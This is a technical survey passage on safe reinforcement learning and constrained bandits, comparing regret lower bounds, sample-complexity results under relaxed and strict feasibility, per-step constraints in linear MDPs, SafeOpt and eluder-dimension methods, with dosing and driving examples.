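### Factors that the lower bounds do not match

The table leaves out constants and logarithms.

| Source | Lower bound on regret | Safety requirement | Margins |
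| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pacchiano and colleagues | max{√(AT), (1 − r₀)/g²} | every policy safe (the proof needs only the average policy) | g = ρ |
| Stradi and colleagues | √K/ρ | positive violation grows more slowly than √K | only ρ matters |
| Genalti and colleagues | √T/ρ in the worst case | every policy safe | g = ρ |
| Zuo and Stradi | √T/ρ + 1/(gρ) | every policy safe | any g up to ρ |

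The regret bound of MA-OPS has the same dependence on T, g and ρ as the lower bound in the last row. On a one-step process, the MA-OPS bound is √(AT)/ρ + A/(gρ). Its leading term exceeds the larger of the lower bounds √(AT) and √T/ρ by a factor of min(√A, 1/ρ), which is 10 with 100 actions and ρ = 0.1. The second term has a factor of A that the lower bounds do not match. LC-LUCB has regret of order d√T/g, so for linear bandits with g = ρ and a baseline reward well below 1, the corresponding gap is min(d, 1/ρ).

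The gap is much larger for episodic processes. Zuo and Stradi's hard problems have one state, one step and three actions, so they don't show how regret grows with S, A or H. Extending the three-action problem over an episode gives some dependence on H. If the first action determines both the reward of every later step and the probability that these steps all have cost 1 instead of 0, then rewards and margins both grow by a factor of about H, and the bound √K/ρ becomes about H²√K/ρ. The unconstrained lower bound √(SAH³K) also applies, because the constraint may be one that every policy satisfies.

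For 100 states, 10 actions, 20 steps and ρ = 2, these two lower bounds are about 200√K and 2,800√K. The leading term for MA-OPS, H³S√(AK)/ρ, is about 1,300,000√K, or 450 times the larger lower bound. Part of that factor may be unavoidable. The effects of a large process and a small margin on regret multiply in the upper bounds, and none of these lower bounds rules out that they multiply for every safe learner.

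The number of constraints, m, matters least. The regret bounds of OPB and MA-OPS depend on m only through logarithms and the margins, so for fixed margins a lower bound can grow with m by at most a logarithmic factor.

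## How many samples it takes to find a good safe policy

A doctor who must keep every patient safe collects data slowly, and the lower bounds on regret measure the reward she loses through that caution. If she can instead test doses on a computer model of the body, where an overdose harms nobody, only the policy she finally recommends has to be good and safe. She then wants to find that policy with as few tests as possible.

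With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy must have expected reward within ε of the best safe policy's. Its expected cost may exceed the threshold by up to ε under relaxed feasibility and not at all under strict feasibility. Even with free exploration, the bounds for strict feasibility depend on the Slater margin ρ, while those for relaxed feasibility do not.

### Loosening or tightening the threshold

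A bandit with unrelated arms shows where the difference comes from. Suppose the doctor tries every dose equally often, until her estimates of each dose's mean reward and mean cost are off by at most e. A policy's reward and cost are averages over doses, so her estimates for any policy are also off by at most e.

For relaxed feasibility, the learner picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose estimated cost is at most τ + e. The best safe policy is in this set, so the chosen policy's reward is at most 2e lower. Its cost exceeds the threshold τ by at most 2e. Estimating rewards and costs to within e = ε/2 is therefore enough.

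For strict feasibility, she has to lower the limit on estimated cost to τ − e. Whatever she picks is then truly safe, but the best safe policy may fail the test. A mixture that puts weight 2e/ρ on a policy with margin ρ is certain to pass. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, mixing loses at most 2e/ρ, and the total loss is at most

2e · (1 + 1/ρ)

To keep this below ε, she needs estimates that are more accurate by a factor of 1 + 1/ρ, which takes (1 + 1/ρ)² times as many tests. That is 9 times as many for ρ = 0.5 and 441 times as many for ρ = 0.05.

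### The first bounds for episodic processes

In *Learning with Safety Constraints*, HasanzadeZonuzy, Bura and colleagues (2020) studied relaxed feasibility in episodic processes with the same transition probabilities at every step. One of their algorithms uses a simulator (also called a generative model) to draw the same number of next states for every state and action, and builds a confidence interval for each transition probability. It then solves the same kind of linear program as OptCMDP. It uses the intervals because the estimated process may have no feasible policy even when the true one does.

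With m constraints, the number of simulated transitions is

256 · S²AH³ · log(12(m + 2)SAH/δ) / ε²

With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and δ = 0.05, going from one constraint to 100 raises the total number of transitions by only 28%. With one constraint and ε = 0.2, the total is already 41 billion.

Their other algorithm learns from whole episodes, and at most about S²AH²/ε² of them use a policy that misses the reward target or a cost target by more than ε. The learner can't tell from this bound when the last such episode has passed. The algorithm stops only after visiting every state and action a set number of times, which may never happen if some state is hard to reach.

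Both bounds contain a factor of S², while a factor of S is enough without constraints. The usual proof of the smaller factor relies on backward induction, which fails under a constraint on total cost. HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues therefore prove accuracy for every policy at once, which adds the extra factor of S.

In simulations on small grids, averaged over 25 runs, both algorithms reached the optimal reward. The online one needed fewer samples because it concentrated them on the states that good policies visit. In one of these problems, the agent had to avoid a bad state and the threshold was zero, so no policy could satisfy the constraint with any margin. Relaxed feasibility still makes sense there, but a bound containing 1/ρ² would be infinite.

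### A simulator method without the extra factor of S

In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022) removed the extra factor of S. They study discounted processes, which never end but weight a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, for some γ below 1. The total discounted reward is then at most 1/(1 − γ). This bound takes the place of the episode length, so H denotes it until the discussion returns to episodes.

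Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It draws N next states from the simulator for every state and action, and estimates the transition probabilities from them.
2. It adds a small random amount to every reward.
3. It loosens the cost threshold for relaxed feasibility, or tightens it for strict feasibility.
4. It runs the primal-dual loop on the estimated process and rounds the price, after each update, to the nearest value on a fixed grid.
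5. It returns a policy that picks one of the loop's policies at random and follows it from then on.

All the data come from step 1. The loop may need many iterations, on the order of H⁴/ε⁴ for relaxed feasibility, which add computing time but require no more samples.

The rounding keeps the number of relevant policies small, because the loop can produce only one policy per Lagrange multiplier on the grid. The grid has about H³/ε³ multipliers, and a bound that covers all of them at once grows only with the logarithm of their number, which is about 9 for H = 10 and ε = 0.5. By comparison, there are A^S ways to assign one action to each state, and the logarithm of that number is S log A, which grows in proportion to S.

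Even for one fixed Lagrange multiplier, the learner's policy depends on the samples, so it may look good only because it fits their errors. The random amounts in step 2 address this. With high probability, they make the best action in every state beat the others by some minimum gap, so a small change in the estimates doesn't change the policy. For each state and action, Vaswani and colleagues use this gap to build a short list of policies without using the samples from that state and action. The learner's policy is on the list, and standard error bounds apply to every policy on it.

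The estimated value of each of the loop's policies is then off by at most about √(H³/N), as in an unconstrained process. Setting this equal to ε gives N = H³/ε² and a total of

SAH³/ε² samples

up to logarithms. No method can do better in general, because this is also the lower bound without constraints.

Loosening the threshold also removes ρ from the bound. A primal-dual loop needs an upper limit on the Lagrange multiplier, and the usual limit, H/ρ, is infinite when no policy has any margin. But if the learner raises the threshold by ε′, the safest policy is at least ε′/2 below the new threshold in the estimated process, so the multiplier is at most about 2H/ε′, whatever ρ is.

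### Why strict feasibility costs (H/ρ)² more

For strict feasibility the learner lowers the threshold by some Δ. The resulting loss in reward is at most about Δ times the price, and the price can be of order H/ρ. To keep the loss below ε, Δ has to be of order ερ/H. The estimated costs must then be accurate to within Δ, since a larger error could make the returned policy unsafe. Replacing ε by ερ/H in the bound for relaxed feasibility gives

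SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) samples

The extra factor, H²/ρ², depends only on the ratio ρ/H, because ρ is a margin on the total cost and can be as large as H.

Vaswani and colleagues illustrate the loss with two arms, here restated with costs. One has reward H and a cost ρ above the threshold. The other has reward 0 and a cost ρ below it. The best safe policy plays each half the time and earns H/2. Suppose the learner knows everything exactly except that it puts the cost of the second arm too high by e. To satisfy the constraint on paper, it has to play that arm with probability

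ρ/(2ρ − e), or about 1/2 + e/(4ρ)

For H = 10, ρ = 1 and e = 0.2, this is 0.556, and the learner loses 0.56 in reward. An error in cost has become an error nearly three times as large in reward. (An error of 0.2 in the other direction would have made the policy unsafe.)

Their lower bound embeds this situation in a larger process. At the start, the learner chooses one of S + 1 branches, each with a cautious state and a rewarding state. The cautious state earns nothing and has margin ρ. The rewarding state breaks the constraint slightly, so the best policy has to mix the two. On a reference branch, the rewarding state has a single action. On each of the other S branches, it has A actions, all slightly worse than the reference action in the base process. The process also has SA variants, each making a different one of these actions slightly better than the reference, and the learner doesn't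 know which.

The difference changes an action's own reward and cost by only about ερ/H. When ρ is small compared with H, this change is far smaller than ε, so the learner could ignore it if there were no constraint. With the constraint, a slightly lower cost lets the policy enter the rewarding state more often, which raises its total reward by about ε. The learner therefore has to test all SA actions to an accuracy of ερ/H. Each test takes about H³ · (H/(ερ))² samples, and the total matches the upper bound up to logarithmic factors. The theorem holds for discount factors close to 1 and sufficiently small ε and δ.

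The algorithm takes ρ as an input, but Vaswani and colleagues also show how to estimate it. The learner ignores the reward and looks for the policy that satisfies the constraint by the widest margin. It starts with a crude tolerance and halves it until the estimated margin is at least nine times the tolerance. With H = 10 and ρ = 1, it stops at a tolerance of about 0.08. The estimate is then within 20% of ρ, and the search takes about SAH³/ρ² samples, never more than the main bound.

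Long-run average rewards and costs per step lie between 0 and 1, and H drops out of the conversion between cost and reward. For this setting, *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* gives a strict-feasibility upper bound that grows as 1/(ε²ρ²), using a method that tightens the constraint by ερ/32. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (2025) covers MDPs with linear structure.

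### Learning from whole episodes

A learner without a simulator cannot jump to an arbitrary state. It has to find policies that lead there. Liu, Li and Yang reach the same rates in this setting, for episodes with H steps and separate transition probabilities at each step:

- relaxed feasibility: SAH³/ε² episodes
- strict feasibility: SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) episodes

In each episode, the learner runs the whole primal-dual loop on the estimated process, with optimistic rewards and costs. It then plays a random mixture of the loop's policies and adds the new data to its dataset. After the last episode, it returns a random mixture of all the policies it has played.

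The obstacle is again that the learner estimates values and transition probabilities from the same data. Liu and colleagues overcome it with doubling batches and rounded Lagrange multipliers. The learner updates its transition estimates for a given state, action and step only when the number of visits has doubled, and then uses only the visits since the previous update. Over K episodes, the estimates for each combination change at most about log₂ K times. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, that allows at most about 9,000 updates in 200,000 episodes. Because there are few updates, the batches can begin and end in relatively few ways, so a proof can treat each way separately and add up the failure probabilities. Discarding the older visits worsens the bound by only a constant factor, since a new batch is as large as all earlier ones together.

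Within one such history, the proof still needs the steps to be independent. Backward induction provides this independence, but a constraint on the whole episode breaks it. Fixing the constraint's Lagrange multiplier restores it, because the learner then solves an unconstrained Markov decision process. The multiplier depends on all the data, so Liu and colleagues also round it to a grid, and the proof covers every value on the grid.

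The learner shifts the threshold as it does with the simulator, raising it by ε/2 for relaxed feasibility and lowering it by ρε/(2H) for strict feasibility. The table gives the resulting numbers of episodes for 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, omitting constants and logarithms.

| ε | ρ | Relaxed feasibility | Strict feasibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1 | 200,000 | 20 million |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 200,000 | 2 billion |
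| 0.1 | 1 | 5 million | 500 million |

A learner that keeps every episode safe can also return one of its past policies, chosen at random. For MA-OPS, the leading term of the regret bound then gives H⁶S²A/(ε²ρ²) episodes, or 2 billion for the first row. That is 100 times the figure for strict feasibility with free exploration, but nobody has shown that safe exploration needs this many episodes.

For the first row, the loop takes about 160,000 iterations per episode under relaxed feasibility and 4 million under strict feasibility, again ignoring constant factors. The learner could avoid most of this computation by reusing the loop's result until its estimates change, since nothing in the loop changes before then.

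### What the online guarantee leaves open

The algorithm's inputs include the rewards, the costs and ρ, although only the settings for strict feasibility depend on ρ, not those for relaxed feasibility. A learner that does not know ρ could presumably estimate it first by minimising cost alone, as with the simulator. This would take about SAH³/ρ² episodes, or 50,000 for the first row of the table. Liu and colleagues write that they build on the assumption of a known safe policy, but their algorithm does not take one as an input.

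During learning, they bound only the signed violation. Under relaxed feasibility the bound is of order εK, or about 100,000 for the 200,000 episodes in the first row. Under strict feasibility, if we ignore constants and the error of the loop, the bound is

√(SAH³K) − K · ρε/(2H)

For the first row, this rises to 500,000 at 20 million episodes and returns to zero only at 80 million. (The 20 million in the table leaves out this factor of 4.)

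The proof seems to imply a somewhat stronger result than the theorem states. Because the learner finishes the loop before it plays, the proof can bound the estimated excess over the shifted threshold in each episode separately. The rest of the true excess comes from estimation errors. If the cost estimates for the played policies are all optimistic, as the bonuses are designed to ensure, these errors have the same sign and cannot cancel. The positive violation would then be of order √(SAH³K) under strict feasibility, or an average of 0.05 per episode after 20 million episodes.

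Even the returned policy is safe only as a mixture, like the coin toss between the two doses.

The lower bound for relaxed feasibility is solid, because the unconstrained lower bound has a proof for finite episodes. For strict feasibility, however, Liu and colleagues adapt the discounted bound by replacing 1/(1 − γ) with H. They argue that learning from episodes cannot be easier than learning from a simulator, because a simulator can generate episodes. But simulating one episode takes H samples, so their argument, taken literally, turns SAH⁵/(ε²ρ²) samples into only SAH⁴/(ε²ρ²) episodes.

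The missing factor of H probably returns because this episodic model has a separate set of transition probabilities for each step, and therefore H times as many to learn as a discounted process, which has the same ones at every step. Without constraints the two effects cancel, and the optimal number is SAH³/ε² for both problems, counted in samples for the discounted one and in episodes for the episodic one. The same cancellation is likely under strict feasibility, but the argument from the discounted bound does not prove it.

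### A faster rate for problems with a clear best corner

Jiang and Ye (2024), in *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process*, aim for relaxed feasibility with far fewer samples when ε is small. In terms of occupancy measures, the feasible policies form a polytope. As in linear bandits with a known polytope, a positive gap Δ separates the optimal corners from the others. For a fixed problem and a simulator, their bound is of order

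log²(1/ε) / (Δε)

with further factors for the size of the process. They extend the result to finite episodes and to learning without a simulator.

Jiang and Ye's algorithm first finds which constraints hold with equality at one optimal corner. It then repeatedly solves the linear equations that define this corner, using better estimates each time. It also tracks the budget for each constraint, and if the solutions so far have used more than their share, the later ones get less. The final policy is the average of all the solutions. They show that the accumulated errors in reward and in cost both grow only logarithmically with the number of samples N, so the average error is about log N/N instead of 1/√N.

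This rate can't hold with high probability for the true reward and cost of the returned policy. Suppose a dose has reward 1 and a mean cost of either 0.48 or 0.52, the alternative has zero reward and zero cost, and the threshold is 0.25. The doctor should give the dose with probability 0.521 if its mean cost is 0.48 and 0.481 if it is 0.52. For ε = 0.01, no single probability is good enough in both cases, so she has to find out which cost is correct. If each observed cost is 0 or 1, this takes about 1,700 tests for 95% confidence. Halving both ε and the difference between the two costs quadruples the number of tests, while the gap between the corners stays near 0.5, so the number of tests grows like 1/ε². A rate of 1/ε is possible only for errors averaged over many repetitions of the whole experiment, where overestimates offset underestimates.

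The bound also grows steeply with the size of the process. Ignoring logarithms and writing H for 1/(1 − γ), the bound without constraints is of order S⁴AH⁴/(Δε). The worst-case bound is of order SAH³/ε². The first bound is smaller only when ε is below Δ/(S³H), which is Δ/10,000 for 10 states and H = 10.

### Data that serve any reward and any threshold

The simulator algorithm of HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues collects data without using rewards or costs. Its accuracy guarantee covers every policy, and for any given reward or cost function, the number of samples depends only on the episode length and the size of the process. A hospital that later changes its limit on side effects or weighs a different benefit could therefore reuse the data and would only have to solve a new linear program.

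This is called reward-free exploration. It is harder online, because the learner has to reach every state that some policy could reach, without a reward to show which states matter. It suits constrained problems well because each Lagrange multiplier in a primal-dual loop gives a different combined reward, and one reward-free data set can serve all of them. Miryoosefi and Jin built a method for constrained reinforcement learning on this idea in 2022.

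The extra factor of S arises because the samples must cover every policy. If the hospital can list in advance the thresholds it might want, it can avoid that factor. In the method of Vaswani and colleagues, the policy for a given Lagrange multiplier does not depend on the threshold, so the same samples work for every threshold on the list, with only a logarithmic increase in the number of samples. For strict feasibility, that number must be large enough for the threshold with the smallest ρ.

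### Identifying the best safe arm

In a bandit, the goal may be to find the single best safe arm, with error probability at most δ, instead of a policy that is good to within ε. This can take far more samples for little benefit. In the arthritis trial that Chen and colleagues used, the 75 mg and 150 mg doses are both safe and differ in efficacy by only 0.004. A trial needs roughly 190,000 patients on each dose to be 95% sure which is better. If a loss of 0.01 is acceptable, the trial doesn't need to tell them apart.

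The learner also has to prove that the winner is safe. The infection rate of the 75 mg dose is 0.026 below the limit, and confirming that it is below the limit with the same confidence takes about 1,300 patients. If the rate were exactly at the limit, no number of patients would be enough. Low regret does not require such a proof, so the slack of the best arm does not appear in the regret bound for double optimism.

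When the learner may mix arms, it cannot identify the best safe policy exactly at all. In the two-dose example, the best probability for the high dose is

(τ − cost of low dose) / (cost of high dose − cost of low dose)

The estimated costs always contain some error, and any error changes this number slightly. Das, Azize and Basu describe this instability in *Safely Optimal*. The learner can still find which arms the best policy mixes, or accept a policy within ε of the best.

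A more modest goal is to find out whether any safe action exists. Gangrade, Pacchiano and colleagues use Thompson sampling for this problem. For unrelated arms, the learner can answer once its error bars are smaller than ρ, which takes about A/ρ² pulls. With five arms and ρ = 0.05, that is 2,000 pulls, ignoring constants. If every arm is unsafe, the error bars must instead be smaller than the least amount by which an arm exceeds the threshold. Finding a strictly safe policy within ε = 0.05 of the best takes about A/(ε²ρ²) pulls, or 800,000 in the same example.

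## Constraints at every step and richer models

A limit on expected total cost allows a policy to be dangerous at some moments if it is harmless at others. Suppose a treatment lasts 20 weeks, each week's side effects cost between 0 and 1, and the expected total may be at most 10. A policy that causes the worst possible side effects for ten weeks and none for the other ten meets this limit. A per-step constraint instead requires

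c_h(s, a) ≤ τ

for every action the learner takes, in whatever state it has reached. With τ = 0.5 the total still stays at or below 10, but the ten bad weeks are no longer allowed. This can be stricter than necessary. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a drone, which may use a lot of power for a short time as long as its battery never runs empty.

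Planning is easier under a per-step constraint. If the learner knew the costs and every state had a safe action, it could delete the unsafe actions in each state and solve the resulting ordinary MDP by backward induction, without needing to randomise.

### SLUCB-QVI

Visit counts are of little use when there are too many states to visit. A linear MDP describes each state and action by a vector φ(s, a) of d known features, and assumes

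reward = ⟨φ(s, a), θ_h⟩, cost = ⟨φ(s, a), μ_h⟩, P_h(s′ | s, a) = ⟨φ(s, a), ν_h(s′)⟩

with θ_h, μ_h and ν_h unknown. If the features are non-negative and add up to 1, for example, there are d fixed lotteries over next states, and each action mixes them in known proportions. The expected value of the next state is then linear in φ(s, a) too, so the learner can estimate it by least squares, however many states there are.

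*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) combined this model with per-step constraints. Before each episode, its algorithm, SLUCB-QVI, works backwards from the last step. In each state it keeps the actions whose pessimistic cost estimate is at most τ. It estimates their values by regressing the reward plus the estimated value of the next state on the features, and adds an exploration bonus. It then plays the kept action with the highest estimated value plus bonus.

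As in LC-LUCB, the bonus must compensate for a best action that fails the safety test. Its multiplier is 1 + 2H/g, where g is the smallest baseline margin in any state. H appears because a cautious action can reduce the reward of the whole remaining episode. The stated regret is

Õ( d^{3/2} H³ √K / g )

which is H/g times the bound for the corresponding unconstrained algorithm.

The learner must know a safe action and its cost in every state, and the features available in each state must form a star-convex set around that action. If the cost is unknown, the learner can estimate it by playing the safe action between 16 log K/g² and 64 log K/g² times, but it needs a separate estimate for each state, which is impractical when there are very many states. A randomised version, RSLUCB-QVI, limits only the expected cost of the action drawn in each visited state. It has regret of the same order and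 does not need star-convexity.

In simulations with five features and three steps, Amani and colleagues compared SLUCB-QVI with an unconstrained learner that maximised reward minus a fixed multiple of cost. Raising the multiple reduced both the unconstrained learner's violations and its reward, while SLUCB-QVI had no violations.

### An error in the proof and its repair

Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints*, found that the regret proof for SLUCB-QVI does not hold. The algorithm uses the same data to estimate the next state's value and to run the regression that contains this value. The usual remedy is to prove the error bound for every value function that could arise. This requires a covering, which is a finite list of functions with at least one close to each possible value function. The error bound grows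 with the logarithm of the list's length.

Without constraints, a covering of the estimated action values also covers the state values, because if two estimates differ by at most 0.01 for every action, their maxima also differ by at most 0.01. But SLUCB-QVI takes the maximum over an estimated safe set, which also depends on the data. Two runs with identical action values can therefore have very different state values, and the original proof does not account for this.

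Star-convexity repairs the argument. If the safety estimates change by a small amount Δ, every previously allowed action has a slightly scaled-down copy that is allowed now. The scaling factor is at least τ/(τ + Δ) when the baseline has zero cost, so the maximum changes only a little. A smaller τ requires a finer list, which adds a factor of √log(1/τ) to the regret bound. With ten features, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, a threshold of 0.01 widens the error bars on values by only about 11%.

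The repaired theorem also uses a separate bonus for uncertainty about costs, so the margin no longer multiplies the larger error bars on values. With a baseline of zero cost, so that g = τ, its regret is

Õ( (d^{3/2}H² + dH²/g) √K )

For d = 10, H = 20 and g = 0.1, this is about 50 times smaller than the original bound, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Action sets with gaps

A car about to merge can drive slowly and let the oncoming traffic pass, or accelerate and go first. It would crash at speeds in between, so the safe actions form two separate groups and the set of safe actions is not star-convex.

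Roknilamouki and colleagues show with a small example that the covering can then become very large. Actions are numbers in [0, 1/3] or [2/3, 1], larger actions give more reward, and action a is allowed in state s if γ·s·a ≤ τ. As the unknown γ falls, the best allowed action jumps from 1/3 to 2/3 in one state after another, so the covering needs at least as many functions as there are states.

The alternative, the Local Point Assumption, requires regularity only near the baseline and near the cost threshold τ. In every state, the available features must include a ball of radius ε around the baseline. An action whose cost is within ι of τ must also have scaled-down copies available until its cost falls to τ − ι. Elsewhere the feature set may have gaps. This condition is not always weaker than star-convexity, since a finite set of line segments meeting at the baseline is star-convex but contains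 no such ball in two or more dimensions.

The algorithm NCS-LSVI starts with random actions at distance ε from the baseline, which are close enough to be safe whatever the cost vector is. This continues until small changes in the estimates can no longer open or close distant parts of the action set. It then proceeds like the repaired SLUCB-QVI. The opening phase lasts on the order of d²/(ε²ι²) episodes, each of which can lose up to H. (The theorem for the later phase has one more factor of H than the paper's abstract.)

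For ten features, τ = 0.5 and ε = ι = 0.1, the theorem requires at least 32 million opening episodes. In a simulated merging task, 2,000 were enough for sublinear regret. A separate module already prevented collisions in that task, so the learner only had to learn to stay in its lane, which it did in every run.

### Safe actions that lead to unsafe states

SLUCB-QVI and NCS-LSVI assume that every state has a safe action. In practice, a harmless action can lead to a state with no safe action. For example, a car can enter a narrow road safely and then be unable to stop before an obstacle.

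Shi, Liang and Shroff (2023), in *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints*, let the cost depend on the next state as well as on the current state and action. The limit must hold for every next state that has positive probability, however small. Their algorithm, LSVI-NEW, builds its safe sets backwards. It keeps an action only if

- its pessimistic cost is at most τ for every possible next state, and
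- every possible next state is in the estimated safe set for the following step.

A state with no remaining action is unsafe, so the algorithm also removes any earlier action that could lead there.

Exploration also becomes harder, because uncertainty about a state three steps later may prevent the learner from taking the best first action, even if it knows everything about the first step. The algorithm therefore adds bonuses for uncertainty about costs at the current step, at later steps and at the start of the episode.

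The learner must know which next states are possible, though not how likely they are. Missing a possible state could lead it into danger, and including an impossible one could keep it from ever trying the best action. It must also know a safe policy and that policy's costs in every state the policy can reach. The features must be star-convex in a suitable sense, and similar features must lead to similar rewards and similar later states. Without this last condition, the learner could get close to the best safe action and still earn much less.

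The regret is

Õ( d^{3/2} H³ √K / Δ_c )

Here Δ_c is the baseline margin minus a bound on how much the cost of one action can vary with the next state. If the baseline is 0.3 below the threshold and this variation is at most 0.2, then Δ_c is 0.1. If the variation can exceed 0.3, the theorem gives no guarantee.

Shi and colleagues also prove that every safe algorithm has regret of at least

max{ dH√K / (16√2), H / (24Δ_c²) }

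on some problem. They conclude that the dependence on Δ_c is necessary, but in this lower bound it appears only in a term that does not grow with K.

They use a linear mixture MDP, whose features describe the state, the action and the next state together. They argue that in a linear MDP every state can eventually be reached from every other, so no algorithm could avoid the unsafe ones. This does not hold in general, because any finite MDP is a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair, and some finite MDPs have states that are easy to avoid.

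### A limit on total cost with too many states to list

The tabular methods that keep every episode's expected cost within the limit solve a linear program with at least one variable for each combination of state, action and step. The linear MDP assumption reduces the number of quantities to learn, but not the size of this program.

Mixing policies is also more complicated than mixing actions. Suppose a two-week treatment causes side effects, with cost 1, only in patients who take the high dose in both weeks. Tossing a coin at the start to choose between "always high" and "always low" gives an expected cost of 1/2, whereas tossing a new coin each week gives 1/4. To match the single toss, a policy has to weight the two options in each state by how likely each is to lead there, which again requires a number for every state.

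The baseline causes a related problem in episodic processes, where it is a whole policy and no single feature vector describes its total cost. In a linear bandit, the baseline is a single known vector, so the learner can remove the uncertainty about its cost.

Kitamura and colleagues first solve this problem for bandits. Their learner plays the baseline only while the error bar on the baseline's own cost exceeds half the margin g. As with S-COLTS, this takes about d²/g² rounds, up to logarithms. The remaining regret is of order d√K/g, the same as for OPLB. (The paper writes √(d³K)/g, but substituting its own constants into its theorem gives d√K/g.)

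Their algorithm for linear constrained MDPs, OPSE-LCMDP, uses the same rule for the baseline but replaces the linear program with softmax policies, whose action probabilities vary smoothly with the actions' estimated values. It uses bisection to find a single number that balances optimism about reward against pessimism about the constraint. Its computing time does not depend on the number of states. The best earlier algorithm for this problem needed time of order K^H and still allowed violations of order √K.

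With high probability every episode is safe, and the regret is

Õ( √(d⁵H⁸K) / g )

plus a term of order 1/g². With ten features, ten actions and 20 steps, the leading term is smaller than that of DOPE+ once there are more than about 9,000 states. But with g = 1 it falls below the trivial limit of HK only after 6.4 trillion episodes, even without constants and logarithms. The method also handles only one constraint.

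Kitamura and colleagues left open whether safe algorithms can avoid the factor 1/g in front of √K. Safe algorithms cannot avoid it when the baseline is the safest policy, because Zuo and Stradi's later three-action problem, where this factor is unavoidable, is also a small linear MDP.

| Algorithm | What must stay within the limit | Leading regret term | Main restriction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
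| SLUCB-QVI, repaired | every action | (d^{3/2}H² + dH²/g)√K | star-convex features |
| LSVI-NEW | every possible transition | d^{3/2}H³√K/Δ_c | known possible next states, smooth rewards and transitions |
| OPSE-LCMDP | expected total cost of every episode | d^{5/2}H⁴√K/g | one constraint |

### Linear models with a simulator

If only the final policy has to be safe, a simulator avoids most of these difficulties. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* treats discounted MDPs, with H again standing for 1/(1 − γ). Its algorithm draws samples at only about d state-action pairs, chosen so that their features cover those of all other pairs. It then runs a primal-dual loop on the stored samples. Each iteration calls an ordinary solver for unconstrained linear MDPs and a routine that estimates the resulting policy's cost.

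The numbers of samples, up to logarithms, are

- relaxed feasibility: d²H⁴/ε²
- strict feasibility: d²H⁶/(ε²ρ²)

For ten features, H = 10, ε = 0.5 and ρ = 1, these are 4 million and 400 million samples. Under relaxed feasibility, the linear method needs fewer samples than the optimal tabular one when the number of state-action pairs exceeds d²H, which is 1,000 in this example.

The lower bound for unconstrained linear MDPs is d²H³/ε², so the result for relaxed feasibility is optimal to within a factor of H. There is no matching lower bound for strict feasibility in the linear model. Based on the tabular case, the paper conjectures that the strict-feasibility bound already has the optimal dependence on d, ε and ρ.

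### SafeOpt and kernel methods

A drug's effects may not be linear in any features the doctor can write down. Sui, Gotovos, Burdick and Krause introduced SafeOpt for such problems in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). A Gaussian process is a probability model for unknown functions. It assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs, and it gives an estimate and an error bar at every input.

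SafeOpt starts from a few inputs known to be safe and uses the smoothness of the cost function to certify nearby inputs as safe. For example, if the cost of a 10 mg dose is at most 0.3, the threshold is 0.5, and the cost can rise by at most 0.05 per mg, then every dose from 10 to 14 mg is safe. It tests safe inputs that might be the best or might enlarge the safe region, starting with those that have the widest error bars.

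SafeOpt assumes smoothness instead of star-convexity, but its guarantee uses a weaker benchmark. The algorithm finds nearly the best input that it can reach through safe steps. If a better safe region lies beyond an unsafe one, it never reaches that region, and the guarantee does not count this as a loss.

That guarantee concerns the number of tests, not regret. Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis proved a regret bound for safe Gaussian-process bandits in 2020. In 2022, Zhou and Ji studied kernel bandits in which the learner may exceed the limit in single rounds as long as the total violation stays small.

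Regret bounds for kernel methods replace the dimension with the information gain, which is half the logarithm of a determinant that plays the role of det V_t in linear bandits. The information gain grows like d log T for linear functions. For the common squared-exponential kernel with D inputs, the standard bound on it grows like (log T)^{D+1}, which at a million rounds is about 190 for one input and 36,000 for three, ignoring constants. Kernel methods therefore allow almost any smooth function of one or two inputs, but their guarantees weaken quickly as inputs are added.

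### The eluder dimension

The eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy in 2013, is the usual measure of how long uncertainty can last for general classes of functions. An action is informative at scale ε if two functions in the class nearly agree on all earlier actions but differ by more than ε on this one. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of actions that are all informative at some common scale no smaller than ε. For linear functions, it is about d, up to a logarithmic factor.

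Pacchiano and colleagues use it in OPNLB, their algorithm for nonlinear rewards and costs. The constraint applies to the policy's expected cost, so the learner can mix by lottery, as in OPLB, and the mixing rule still works when costs are nonlinear. Hu, Simchi-Levi and Azizan, in the 2026 version of *Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression*, give the regret of OPNLB as

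Õ( √(T d_E) + d_E )

for finite classes and a fixed safety margin, where d_E combines the eluder dimensions for reward and cost.

The eluder dimension can be very large even for simple function classes. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 actions has reward 1 and the rest have reward 0. This class has 1,000 candidate functions, and the natural logarithm of its size is about 7. But its eluder dimension is about 1,000, because each failed action rules out only one candidate.

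### Offline regression in place of the eluder dimension

The algorithm of Hu and colleagues, CS-UCCB, relies on ordinary regression. In each round it fits one function to all past rewards and another to all past costs. It then does the following:

1. It keeps every cost function whose predictions on the past data are close enough to the fitted one.
2. It allows only those lotteries over actions whose expected cost is at most τ under every function it has kept.
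3. It plays the allowed lottery with the largest sum of estimated reward, a bonus for actions it has rarely chosen in this context, and 1/g times the remaining uncertainty about cost.

The limit applies to each patient's own expected cost, so a low risk for one patient cannot offset a high risk for another. For A actions the regret is

Õ( √(AT(D_r + E_r)) + √(T D_c(D_c + E_c)) / g )

Here D_r and D_c measure the sizes of the reward and cost classes on a logarithmic scale, and E_r and E_c bound the total squared errors of the regressions. The margin affects only the cost term.

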